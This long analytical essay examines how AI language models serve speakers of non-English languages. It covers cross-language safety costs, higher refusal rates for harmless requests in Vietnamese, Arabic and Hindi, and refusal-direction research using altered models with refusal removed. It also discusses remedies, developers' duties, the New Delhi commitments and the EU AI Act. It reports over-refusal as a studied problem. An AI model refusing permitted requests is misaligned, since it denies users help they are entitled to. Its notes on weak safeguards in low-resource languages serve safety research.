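The study covers four models with downloadable weights: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 32B. Each answered 300 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program. GPT-4o translated the requests from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which of the two replies was more helpful and by how much. It judged every pair twice, in opposite orders, because automated judges can favor whichever reply comes first.

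The Safety Cost is the altered copy's average score, in percent:

| Model | English | Mean of the other five languages | Difference | Difference for replies of similar length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Safety Cost was higher than in English in 13 of 20 combinations of model and language, which doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that users of other languages "consistently" bear a higher Safety Cost. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 had a clearly higher Safety Cost in all five other languages. Llama 3.3 showed almost no increase on average, and Qwen3 had its highest Safety Cost in English.

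Qwen3's result also depends on how the model is run. The table shows its figures without step-by-step reasoning. The paper's full list of costs gives different figures for Qwen3, apparently with reasoning turned on, and the mean difference there is only about −1.

The paper also claims that the gap widens for languages with fewer resources. But the measure behind that claim includes only the size of the difference from English, not its direction, so a language where Qwen3's cost is 12 points lower than in English counts as much as one where Gemma's is 12 points higher. A wider gap therefore doesn't show that speakers of those languages are worse off.

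A Safety Cost of 50 means that the judge had no overall preference. Gemma's cost was well below 50 in every language, so on balance the judge found the safety-trained version more helpful, in Thai as well as in English. One reason may be that removing the tendency to refuse also slightly damaged the copy, which averaged 62.2 percent on ordinary exams, compared with 66.0 for the original. Gemma's 19 points therefore mean that the safety-trained version had a smaller advantage outside English, not that safety training left Thai speakers with a worse model overall.

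### How far to trust the judge

Yoon, Park and Ritter checked their results, and the extra disadvantage they found with Gemma and Qwen2.5 mostly held up. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese each compared about 100 pairs of replies. When neither the person nor the AI judge called a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93 percent of the time. No native speakers compared the Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai replies. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, gave similar gaps on a sample, and so did GPT-5-mini when it read English translations of the replies.

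Judges often prefer longer answers. When the comparison included only pairs of similar length, the extra loss was 69 percent as large as before for Gemma and 73 percent as large for Qwen2.5.

Damage to the altered copies is a more serious worry because it could differ by language. To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison with 300 everyday requests unrelated to safety. Qwen2.5's gap disappeared, falling from +10.9 to −0.1. Gemma's fell from +19.3 to +6.2, so roughly a third of its gap may have nothing to do with sensitive topics.

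One way service is worse is that some models refuse harmless requests more often in Vietnamese than in English. On the hardest of the three sets of requests, Gemma refused 22 percent of harmless requests in English and 53 percent in Vietnamese. Qwen2.5 refused 12 and 26 percent, and Llama 10 and 19 percent. Qwen3 refused about as often in both languages. Gemma is therefore much more likely to refuse a harmless question about a sensitive topic when the user asks it in Vietnamese rather than English.

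On the other two sets, the gap between English and other languages was usually much smaller in refusals than in Safety Cost, so refusals explain only part of the extra Safety Cost. When both versions answered, the judge mostly preferred one reply because it was more practical or covered more. These differences can be slight. In one of the paper's examples, both versions of Qwen2.5 explain how to test security cameras, and the judge prefers the altered copy's answer because its checklist has a few more items. A shorter checklist hardly seems a serious burden, and safety training may not have caused it.

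### The double penalty

The most striking claim in *Who Pays More for Safety?* is that most of the other languages suffer a double penalty, with weaker protection as well as a higher Safety Cost. The paper measures protection by Safety Gain, which is the altered copy's rate of unsafe replies minus the original's. Llama's altered copy, for example, gave unsafe replies to 30.5 percent of harmful prompts in English and the original to 7.9 percent, so its Safety Gain is 22.5 points. The same subtraction for the other models and languages gives:

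| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.5 | 21.6 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 65.1 | 70.5 |

In nine of the 20 cases, the gain is smaller and the cost is higher than in English. In six of the nine, the gain is smaller by only 1.0 to 2.5 points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 315 prompts, so these differences amount to between three and eight prompts, which chance could easily produce. The other three cases are Llama in Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean, where the gain is 4 to 6 points smaller. The loss of protection looks more likely to be real in these cases, but the extra cost is under 5 points.

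Safety Gain can also mislead. Qwen2.5 in Thai counts as a double penalty because its gain is 2.5 points smaller than in English, even though the safety-trained model gave unsafe replies to fewer of the harmful prompts in Thai (3.2 percent) than in English (6.7 percent). The gain is smaller only because the altered copy was less dangerous in Thai than in English, which gives Thai speakers no reason to complain.

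The paper attributes the small loss in Qwen3's service quality outside English to safeguards that fail to engage there. This explanation seems too strong. Safety training cut Qwen3's unsafe replies from at least 75 percent to 10 percent or less in every language, and the model ended up safer in Chinese than in English. Korean was the only language with a clearly smaller improvement.

A further experiment gives the explanation some support. The researchers trained two small versions of Qwen3 from the same starting point on the same 60,000 examples in six languages. They mixed in 20,000 more examples, which were unrelated to safety for one model and showed safe behavior in English for the other. The Safety Cost was 57.9 in English and averaged 41.6 in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. (Korean had to be left out because the small models wrote broken Korean.) When safety training is all in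 English, English speakers seem to lose the most helpfulness. The result also suggests that the pattern in the larger Qwen3 isn't an accident of how the altered copy was made.

These results are weak evidence about Yoruba or Hausa. Arabic and Chinese have a great deal of text online, and even Thai, which the study treats as low-resource, is in class 3, the middle of Joshi and colleagues' scale. The models are also much less capable than the current best ones. The method requires an altered copy of the model, so outside researchers can't apply it to a closed model such as Claude.

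### Refusals by a commercial model

For closed models, the closest substitute is the developer's own count of refusals. In February 2026, Anthropic published the share of harmless requests on sensitive topics that its models refused in seven languages. These are the figures for English and the three languages with the highest rates for Claude Opus 4.6, in percent:

| Model | English | Korean | Hindi | Arabic |
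| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 1.49 | 1.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Opus 4.6 refused about one harmless request in 270 in English and one in 92 in Arabic. Both rates are low, but the Arabic rate is about three times the English one. Opus 4.5 was nearly seven times as likely to refuse a harmless request in Hindi as in English. On harmful requests, Opus 4.6 was slightly less safe in English than in the other six languages. It therefore seems to have been a little more cautious overall in Arabic and Hindi, which is a different problem from being worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

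The standard test was probably too easy to show the full difference. Anthropic also tried a harder set of harmless requests, many with long justifications or academic framing. Sonnet 4.5, which had refused almost nothing on the standard test, refused 8.5 percent of these, while Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04 percent. The harder test was only in English, so it can't show whether a Hindi speaker who explains herself at length would be refused more often.

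### When a different reply is a worse one

Replies can also differ in what they emphasize. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examines 309,815 anonymized conversations in which someone asked for a subjective judgment, such as whether to take a new job. The conversations were split evenly across three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Anthropic's chat site.

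A program recorded which of 339 values, such as encouragement, accuracy or brevity, appeared in each conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tended to occur together and summarized the patterns in four scales: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution. Execution here means giving a polished, confident answer instead of dwelling on uncertainty. When comparing languages, the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

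Warmth and rigor varied most across languages. Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more politeness, humor and praise for people's ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, with more corrections and requests for evidence. English replies leaned most toward caution and depth, while Arabic replies leaned toward deference and brevity. Dutch replies were more open about errors, and Indonesian replies focused more on getting the task done.

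These are tendencies across thousands of conversations, and the four scales together account for only 15 percent of the variation, so any single reply depends much more on other things. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, also produced the labels, as The Decoder notes in *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. If that model labels ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, replies in Hindi will look warmer than they feel to a Hindi speaker. Anthropic tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't rule out some remaining bias.

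Claude is probably not unusual in this. The Argument describes a paper that asked several models philosophical questions in six languages, including Swahili, and found that the language seemed to affect the worldview behind the answers.

Anthropic doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable. In its example, two people ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. Whether the Hindi speaker is worse off depends on what the reply leaves out. Suppose the rent would use up all the profit. If both replies point this out and the Hindi one begins with a compliment, the replies differ only in manners, and many Hindi speakers may prefer the compliment. If the Hindi reply praises the plan and never mentions the rent, the Hindi speaker could go ahead with the plan and lose her savings.

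Someone who cares about recognition would add that a developer shouldn't treat the English style as the standard. More caution and correction can be a nuisance, and an Arabic speaker may be glad to get less of both. But a preference for brevity has to be the user's own. Answers in Arabic may be short because users like them that way and ask for it, or because the model can provide less information in Arabic.

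Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving a model the same plans, with known flaws, in each language and counting how often its replies mention the flaws. If the model mentioned fewer flaws in one language, speakers of that language would be getting worse service. Researchers could then show people a warm reply and a rigorous one with the same content and ask which they would rather have received. A difference in preferences between language groups would be a reason for replies to vary.

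### Who uses chatbots

If a service is worse or more expensive in some languages, fewer of their speakers are likely to use it. Raw usage numbers are consistent with this. In its September 2025 Economic Index, Anthropic estimated that people in Nigeria used Claude about a fifth as much as expected for the country's working-age population. But income and internet access could explain most of this gap, and English is Nigeria's official language.

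In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to isolate the effect of language on AI use. They used a statistical method called regression to adjust for social, economic and demographic differences between countries. In countries where low-resource languages predominate, the share of people who use AI was about 20 percent lower than those other factors would predict. For example, a country predicted to have 10 percent of its people using AI would have about 8 percent.

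This is fairly good evidence that language matters, though it can't show why. Countries with low-resource languages may also have fewer schools, less reliable electricity or fewer ways to pay a foreign company, and a regression can only adjust for factors that have been measured. Even if language is the cause, people may stay away because the replies are poor, because the app's menus are in English, or because nobody has told them in their own language what a chatbot is for.

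A national figure also doesn't show differences within a country. A banker in Lagos who writes to a chatbot in English counts as a Nigerian user, while someone who speaks only Yoruba may never have tried one. The effect on such people could be much larger than 20 percent. To find out, researchers would have to survey people by the language they speak and include those who tried a chatbot once and gave up.

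## What closing the gap would take and what developers owe

A developer can't owe Hausa speakers a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. Its obligations to them depend partly on why safety training in English fails to carry over to Hausa, and on how well the available remedies work.

### Why safety training doesn't carry over

A model converts each request into long lists of numbers that make up its internal state. Researchers can average these states over many harmful requests, then subtract the average for harmless ones. They call the difference the refusal direction. The further a request pushes the internal state in this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse.

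Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for this refusal signal in 14 languages and found that it was nearly the same in every language where models refuse reliably. When they took the signal from English, German or Thai and strengthened it inside a model, compliance with harmful requests fell to near zero in most of the other languages too. Models apparently learn one way of refusing rather than a separate one for each language.

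But the alarm goes off less often outside English. Three small open models complied with these percentages of 572 harmful prompts:

| Model | English | German | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues think the main reason is that models distinguish harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages. On a scale where 1 means the two groups are completely separate, Llama scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German but complied with far more of the Yoruba prompts.

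The Yoruba figures are probably too high as well. Software translated the prompts and replies, and another program judged the replies. That program may have counted a reply as compliance when the model had only echoed the request, which Anyanwu and colleagues saw Llama 3.1 8B do.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports much weaker transfer in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The researchers calculated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language, then measured how much of the English signal it contained:

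retained signal = (E · L) ÷ (E · E) × 100

E is the English difference, L is the difference in the other language, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A score of 100 means harmful requests in the other language produce the English signal at full strength, and 0 means they don't produce it at all. A negative score means they push the model slightly away from refusing. For Swahili in Llama, E · L was 4.7 and E · E was 17.3, so the model retained 27 percent of the signal. Of the 12 pairs of model and language in the main results, this was the only one above 10 percent, and half were below zero.

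The researchers tested two versions of each harmful prompt to find out whether unfamiliar cultural references were the cause. Native speakers corrected a machine translation for the first version and rewrote it in a local setting for the second. The models' internal representations of the two versions were almost identical, and both kept little of the English signal, so culture doesn't seem to be the main cause here.

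Native speakers also read the replies. Some models plainly couldn't handle the language. Qwen2.5 sometimes answered Twi prompts in French or Wolof, and its Amharic came out as broken script. But Mistral complied with a harmful request in a coherent Swahili reply, so it had understood the request.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* presents its results as evidence that a universal refusal mechanism breaks down in these languages. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' findings less than it seems to. They claim a shared mechanism only for languages in which models already refuse reliably, treat Yoruba as an exception, and warn that their findings may not hold where data is extremely scarce. English is also the only language the two studies have in common.

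The two studies also selected prompts differently. Before calculating the refusal direction in a language, Wang and colleagues removed the harmful prompts that the model wasn't inclined to refuse. The African study kept such prompts, and it had many of them. If a model has one refusal mechanism for all languages and harmful prompts in Hausa rarely trigger it, that would explain both studies' results.

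Some disagreement between the two studies may remain. Strengthening the English signal in Gemma cut compliance with harmful Yoruba prompts from 58 to 28 percent, so the mechanism has some effect even in Yoruba. The African study only measured correlations, and it lists as a limitation that the way models split Amharic into fragments may have distorted its results. Running both methods on the same Hausa prompts would help resolve the disagreement. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones.

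The work needed to close the gap depends on its cause. For Korean, a developer mainly has to train the model to recognize harm, while for Twi it has to train the model in the language itself. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues found wide agreement that the main bottleneck is how much text in a language is included in a model's initial training, since safety training mostly helps in languages the model can already use.

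Their review also describes a less obvious cause, which is that teaching a finished model a new language can weaken its safeguards, even if all the new text is harmless. A Nigerian company that adapts an open model to Hausa could therefore make it less safe while improving its fluency.

### How well the remedies work

Lemofouet and colleagues' review covers tests of five kinds of remedy. These are some of the clearer results:

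| Remedy | Reported effect | What it took |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety data with local content | A classifier for Singapore beat commercial moderation services across 17 tests | Local categories of harm, and text that mixes languages as Singaporeans do |
| Translated data | In Hindi, 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones | A very large model to translate and software to filter |
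| Multilingual classifiers | A classifier for Southeast Asia was 48 percent better at stopping harmful prompts than LlamaGuard, a widely used one | 266,000 prompts in nine languages |
| Translating a message into English and checking it | More accurate than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages | A translation of every message |
| Adjusting a trained model | Fewer harmful replies in low-resource languages, with almost no loss of reasoning ability | A calculation on the model's existing weights |

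The most direct remedy is data from native speakers, who know which idioms signal despair and which insults hurt. But none of these results isolates the effect of having native speakers write the examples. The Southeast Asian classifier learned from a mixture of local and translated prompts. In another project, a language model generated the examples and native speakers only checked them.

Suppose a developer wants 40,000 examples in Hausa, as many as in the Hindi study, and a writer and a checker together spend 15 minutes on each. The work would take 10,000 hours and cost $150,000 at $15 an hour. By this rough estimate, covering a hundred languages would cost $15 million. A large developer could afford this, but the spending would help little if the model barely understands the language or the developer can't find enough qualified people.

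Translated data is cheaper but can easily lose what made a sentence harmful. If translation software turns a vicious slur into a mild complaint, the model learns to refuse something nobody would object to. The Singapore team found that adding carelessly translated examples made its classifier worse. Filtering the data also matters when developers train a model to copy a stronger model's refusals. In one experiment, leaving in ambiguous refusals raised the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards by up to 16.6 percentage points.

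A classifier runs outside the model, so a developer can improve it without retraining the model. It may not need much data, since one team trained a classifier on 1,000 examples and it outperformed larger ones. But a classifier can only flag or block a message. If the student in Ibadan writes that she wants to die, blocking her message may be worse than a clumsy reply. An inaccurate classifier will also block harmless questions about contraception or medicine.

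Translating a message into English before checking it lets developers use the better classifiers that already exist for English. Translation does harm when used to produce training data, but it helps here, perhaps because a checker needs only the gist of a message, while a model imitates its training examples closely. The check still fails when the translation loses the gist. If the software translates an idiom for despair as "I'm tired", the English classifier won't flag it.

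Translation also costs money. The clinic pays $500 a month because its language needs twice as many tokens as English, and it would pay about $350 more if it had Claude Fable 5.1 translate each question into English first. A small translation program would cost far less but would probably miss more idioms.

Adjusting a trained model is the quickest remedy. Researchers can edit the few weights that matter most for safety, or copy whole layers from a safer model, without retraining. These methods carry over a notion of harm learned mostly in English, so they can't enable a model to recognize caste insults that were absent from its training data.

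These methods could also make a model refuse too much. Wang and colleagues strengthened the alarm but reported the effect only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Lemofouet and colleagues add that few researchers have properly tested such methods in African languages, and they expect only marginal gains in languages a model handles poorly.

No single remedy closes the gap, but a developer could begin at once. Within weeks, it could add a translation check for Yoruba messages about self-harm and give the model Nigerian helpline numbers. Tests written by Yoruba speakers might take a few months. To learn Yoruba well, the model would need more Yoruba text and another round of training.

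One large company's experience suggests that such work is feasible. When Anthropic (2026) announced its new office in Bengaluru, it described a company-wide effort to improve its training data in ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. After six months it reported improvements but gave no figures, and said that AI models still perform better in English.

### Four reasons a developer might owe the work

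The political philosopher David Miller argues in "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001) that no single principle settles who should remedy a bad situation. He says we have to weigh the different ways someone can be connected to the problem, such as having caused it or being able to fix it. A developer may have four such connections to speakers of a badly protected language.

**The company causes some of the risk.** If a chatbot tells the mother in Kano to give her child a dangerous dose, the company made the product that gave the advice. It has much the same duty as a thermometer maker to keep its product from hurting its users. But the company didn't cause the shortage of Hausa text or the clinic's closure at night. Its part in causing the harm therefore supports a strong duty to prevent dangerous advice, but a much weaker one to make Hausa replies as good as English ones.

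The student whose idiom the model misses is a harder case. The model didn't put her in danger, but if she wrote to it instead of calling a friend, and it told her to get more sleep, it may have deprived her of help she would otherwise have had.

Several companies can contribute to the same risk. If a Nigerian company weakens a model's safeguards by training it on Hausa, that company causes any resulting harm most directly. The original developer would still have a duty to warn the company, which would take almost no effort.

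**The developer profits from the users.** India is the second-largest market for Claude.ai, and Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its annualized revenue there had doubled since October 2025. It seems unfair to take people's money and spend it on making other people safer. But not all revenue from India comes from people who write in Hindi or Telugu. Nearly half of Claude's use there is for computing and mathematics, and much of that is probably in English.

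Profit is also a poor guide to who needs protection. The mother in Kano pays nothing, and speakers of small languages bring in the least revenue. A company that owed protection only in return for revenue would owe the least to the people it now protects worst. Profit is a better guide to how much a company can reasonably spend on protection.

**The developer can fix the problem.** In Peter Singer's example, someone who walks past a drowning child has to wade in, even though he didn't push the child and has nothing to gain. But ability alone doesn't single out the developer, because governments, foundations and rival companies could also pay for Hausa safety data.

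When a developer keeps its model's weights private, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their leading models, only the developer can adjust the model or add a check to its own app. A foundation could supply excellent Yoruba safety tests, but it would still have to rely on the developer to act on the results.

A developer's obligations are also limited by what it can do. Nobody could reasonably demand that a small model refuse harmful requests as reliably in Twi as in English by next month. But inability excuses a developer only from what it can't yet do. Not knowing how to make a model safe in Twi doesn't excuse a developer from testing it in Twi, and inability becomes a weaker excuse each year that the developer could have collected data and didn't.

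A developer's promise can create a duty that didn't exist before, and it gives critics a definite commitment to cite. But the duty covers only what the developer said it would do, and a developer that promised nothing would owe nothing on this ground. If promises were the only source of duties, the most careless developers could have the lightest ones, which would be strange.

The strongest case for a developer's duty combines causation and ability. A company whose product gives dangerous advice, and which alone can change that product, has a duty to prevent such advice even in a language that earns it nothing. Profit increases how much effort others can expect from the company. Promises matter most for work beyond preventing dangerous advice, such as making everyday replies in Telugu as good as those in English.

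### Listing, warning and withholding

When a company lists Hausa among its supported languages, it invites Hausa speakers to rely on the product. A shop with a pharmacy sign has to meet a higher standard than a neighbor who offers advice, because people reasonably act on the sign. Likewise, a company that lists Hausa should at least have tested how its model handles medicine, self-harm and other serious dangers in Hausa, and fixed the worst failures it found.

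Yong and colleagues found that few developers of multilingual models describe safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. When a developer lists a language as supported, that may mean only that the model does well on exams in that language.

If companies owed a duty only for the languages they list, however, a company could escape it by removing Hausa from the list without changing the model. The mother in Kano has probably never seen the list, and she trusts the model because it answers her in fluent Hausa. By offering those answers, the company also invites her to rely on the model. Its duty begins when it lets the model answer ordinary users in a language, and listing that language strengthens the duty.

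A warning is the cheapest measure, so its absence is hard to excuse. To be useful, it has to appear in Hausa when someone asks about a dose, and it should say what to do instead. "The company has not tested this model's medical advice in Hausa; ask a pharmacist before giving any medicine" would help far more than a line in English under the chat box saying AI can make mistakes.

Even a good warning does little for people like the student's neighbor, who can't switch to English. It does nothing to protect people from someone else's use of a chatbot, such as to write a scam in Hausa. A warning fulfills a developer's duty to be honest about a risk, but only part of the duty to reduce it.

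In the earlier example of 1,000 parents who asked about a fever, withholding the product would spare 20 a dangerous dose but deprive 900 of good advice. A narrower restriction would usually be better. The model could decline to give doses in Hausa and still list the signs that a child needs a hospital. This would make the 20 safer while taking only the riskiest part of the answer from the 900.

A complete block makes sense when bad answers are so common or so severe that people are better off without the service. A company that blocks a language for that reason no longer causes the harm. It may still owe those speakers something if it promised to serve them, or if it could make the service safe at modest expense. If it blocks the language only because that is cheaper than a few months of testing, they have a fair complaint.

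### The New Delhi commitments

Several large developers made a public promise about languages in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced at the India AI Impact Summit on February 19, 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, lists 11 signatories. Seven are foreign companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and four are Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). The list includes neither xAI, whose Grok models did worst in English in one large test, nor any Chinese developer.

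The signatories made two voluntary commitments. The first is to publish statistics on how people use AI in their work. The second is to evaluate their systems' multilingual abilities "on a subset of languages and cultural contexts", according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). The companies keep "flexibility on the choice of tools, benchmarks", and on which AI systems to test. They will also work with local organizations on evaluations for underrepresented languages.

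This leaves nearly everything to the companies. The terms don't specify how many languages a company should test or whether any should be low-resource. They set no standard for a model to meet and no consequence for missing one. The usage statistics are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but ThePrint reports no deadline for the language results. A company could probably satisfy the clause by giving one model a general-knowledge exam in Hindi and Bengali and working with a university on a test in Santali.

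The language clause is also mainly about performance, so for the student in Ibadan it is a promise about her coursework more than her safety. As reported, the clause refers to high-quality experiences and AI that works effectively, and doesn't mention harmful replies, although Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls the two promises "a pair of safety commitments". This emphasis fits the direction of the summits, which, according to Bhatt's *From Safety to Impact* (2026), began in 2023 with the extreme risks of advanced AI and had shifted by New Delhi toward spreading the technology and using it for development.

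Signatories have published some multilingual results since February. Anthropic's September exam results for Claude Fable 5.1 covered ten Indian languages, but Hindi was the only Indian language in its standard test of harmful requests. A Telugu speaker can therefore find evidence that the model knows a good deal about India, but cannot find out how often it gives unsafe replies in Telugu.

Other work was under way before the commitments. Three days before the minister's announcement, Anthropic said it was building tests of farming and legal tasks with the Indian organization Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, and intended to make them public. In CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, a woman writes to a chatbot for help, mixing Hindi and English. Her husband sometimes hits her, and she wants to be safe without sending him to jail. A test translated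 from English would probably leave out both her mix of languages and her reluctance to involve the police.

The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, in which developers describe how they follow an international code of conduct. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports, and reports submitted by September 1, 2026 will feed into the next review. The framework publishes every report, but it covers risk management in general, so a company could probably file a thorough report without giving any results for Telugu.

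The most detailed criticism comes from four researchers at civil-society groups and universities. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the language commitment as a major advance but fear that it could become "a mere box-checking exercise". They point out that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test. Few tests match the setting in which people will use a model. A health test translated from English, for example, may have little on tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West.

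They want local experts to help design and run the tests. Their example is Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and CIP developed with India's community health workers. These workers know which words people use for their symptoms, what keeps them from seeking care, and how long an answer they want.

Bhatia and colleagues also call for evaluators who are independent of the companies. Some developers give selected researchers access to their models, but this lets the developers choose their own evaluators. The critics want legal protection for anyone who tests a model in good faith, regular publication of detailed results, and reports telling the communities that took part what the company changed.

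Publication is probably the most valuable of these demands, and it takes little extra work once a company has done the testing. A table of refusal rates by language would show people with bad intentions which language to use, so a company has good reason to hold back detailed results on weapons until it has fixed the weakness. That reason doesn't extend to results on how a model handles fevers or messages about suicide, because nobody can misuse the fact that its advice on children's medicine is poor in Telugu.

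Independent testing is harder to arrange, because the few qualified readers of a small language may already work for the companies. Bhatia and colleagues want systems to work equally well across languages, but they also give no order of priority, so a developer with money for ten new tests would still have to decide which ten. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers of coverage offer a method for setting priorities, but they don't specify how high the minimum should be.

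The New Delhi language clause adds little to what the signatories already owed, and its main use may be political. A company that has publicly agreed to test its models in more languages will find it harder to call such tests unnecessary, and journalists in Geneva can ask to see the results.

### What falls to states, funders and communities

Developers can't reasonably bear the whole cost, partly because it would fall unevenly among them. If one company pays for a large collection of Hausa text and makes it public, all its rivals can train on it, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. If the company keeps the collection private, the next one has to pay for the same work again. There is a good case for paying for text, dictionaries and basic safety tests collectively, as with roads.

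States are the obvious candidates, at least for their own languages. India's government runs BHASHINI, a language-technology program. According to the Press Information Bureau (2026), the government's news service, BHASHINI and the Gates Foundation have set up a team to find useful text and speech collections, prepare them, and add them to public platforms. Over 10,000 people have joined a related scheme to create and label data (Construction World, *Bhashini Samudaye Onboards Over 10,000 Contributors*).

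States also control services that no developer can supply. A model can't give a Hausa speaker the number of a crisis line that doesn't exist, or send her to a clinic that is always shut. When a ministry buys a chatbot for its hospitals, it can also, without any new law, insist on tests in the languages its patients speak. Because the ministry chose the product and patients may have no alternative, it shares responsibility for what the chatbot tells them.

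Government programs tend to favor official languages. India's tools often cover 22 languages, while people there speak hundreds. A state that has marginalized a language, as Norway did with Sami, owes that language more than an equal share of the budget. Where a state is too poor to pay for this work, or is hostile to a minority, someone else has to do it.

Foundations and international bodies can do so, and can also pay for work that companies and governments would rather avoid, such as independent tests that may embarrass them. At the summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global AI fund. At $150,000 per language, safety examples for all 7,000 languages would cost about $1 billion, a third of that amount. The calculation is unrealistic, because most of those languages have too little text for a model to learn them and some have only a handful of speakers.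 Still, for the few hundred larger languages, finding people and text will probably be harder than finding money.

Shared projects make the money go further. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) notes how few languages have reliable safety tests. It also describes the Aya project, in which Cohere's research arm has released models, training examples and tests in many languages. Anyone can build on these, including a small company in Kano that could not afford to produce them. Funders would do well to require the same openness, unless the community that supplied the data has asked for limits on its use.

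Language communities have knowledge that everyone else lacks, but that doesn't give them a duty to provide it. The mother in Kano didn't create the risk and can't change the model. Expecting Hausa speakers to repair it for free would add to the burden they already carry. A developer that needs their help should pay properly for it and let them refuse.

Those who do take part have some obligations to other speakers. A panel that writes the Hausa safety tests will decide, in effect, what a model may tell millions of people who never chose the panel. Its members should consult beyond their own circle and include women and religious minorities, who may face dangers the others might overlook. They can record disagreements about whether a reply is insulting, but they should ask a pharmacist if they disagree about a child's dose of paracetamol.

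## What regulators can require, with European Union law as the main case

A company can drop a voluntary commitment, but it can't ignore a regulator that can fine it or take its product off the market. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main law of this kind. The Act doesn't require a model to be as safe in one language as in another, but some of its rules require safeguards or tests that a developer couldn't carry out properly in English alone. How much these rules help depends mostly on what the system is for.

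Suppose a Californian company offers one chatbot throughout the EU. A father in Malta asks it in Maltese about his daughter's fever. A teenager in northern Spain tells it in Basque that she has been hurting herself. A pregnant Eritrean woman in Stockholm asks it in Tigrinya whether a painkiller is safe. Maltese is one of the EU's 24 official languages, Basque is official only in parts of Spain, and Tigrinya is official nowhere in the EU.

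The Act covers all three people, but not the mother in Kano. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies to affected people located in the EU, whatever their citizenship, and to companies that sell there, wherever they are based.

### What applies in December 2026

The EU had planned to apply most of the Act from August 2, 2026. In July it postponed the part with the most bearing on language, the rules for high-risk systems. These are AI systems with certain listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients, deciding who gets welfare benefits or examining asylum claims, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the change, blames late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.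 With its final text, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes in full, the timetable is now:

| Rules | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models released earlier) |
| The European Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
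| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems with listed uses | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if unchanged. A public hospital in Malta that installs a system for sorting emergency patients in autumn 2027 could therefore use it unchanged for nearly three years before the high-risk rules applied.

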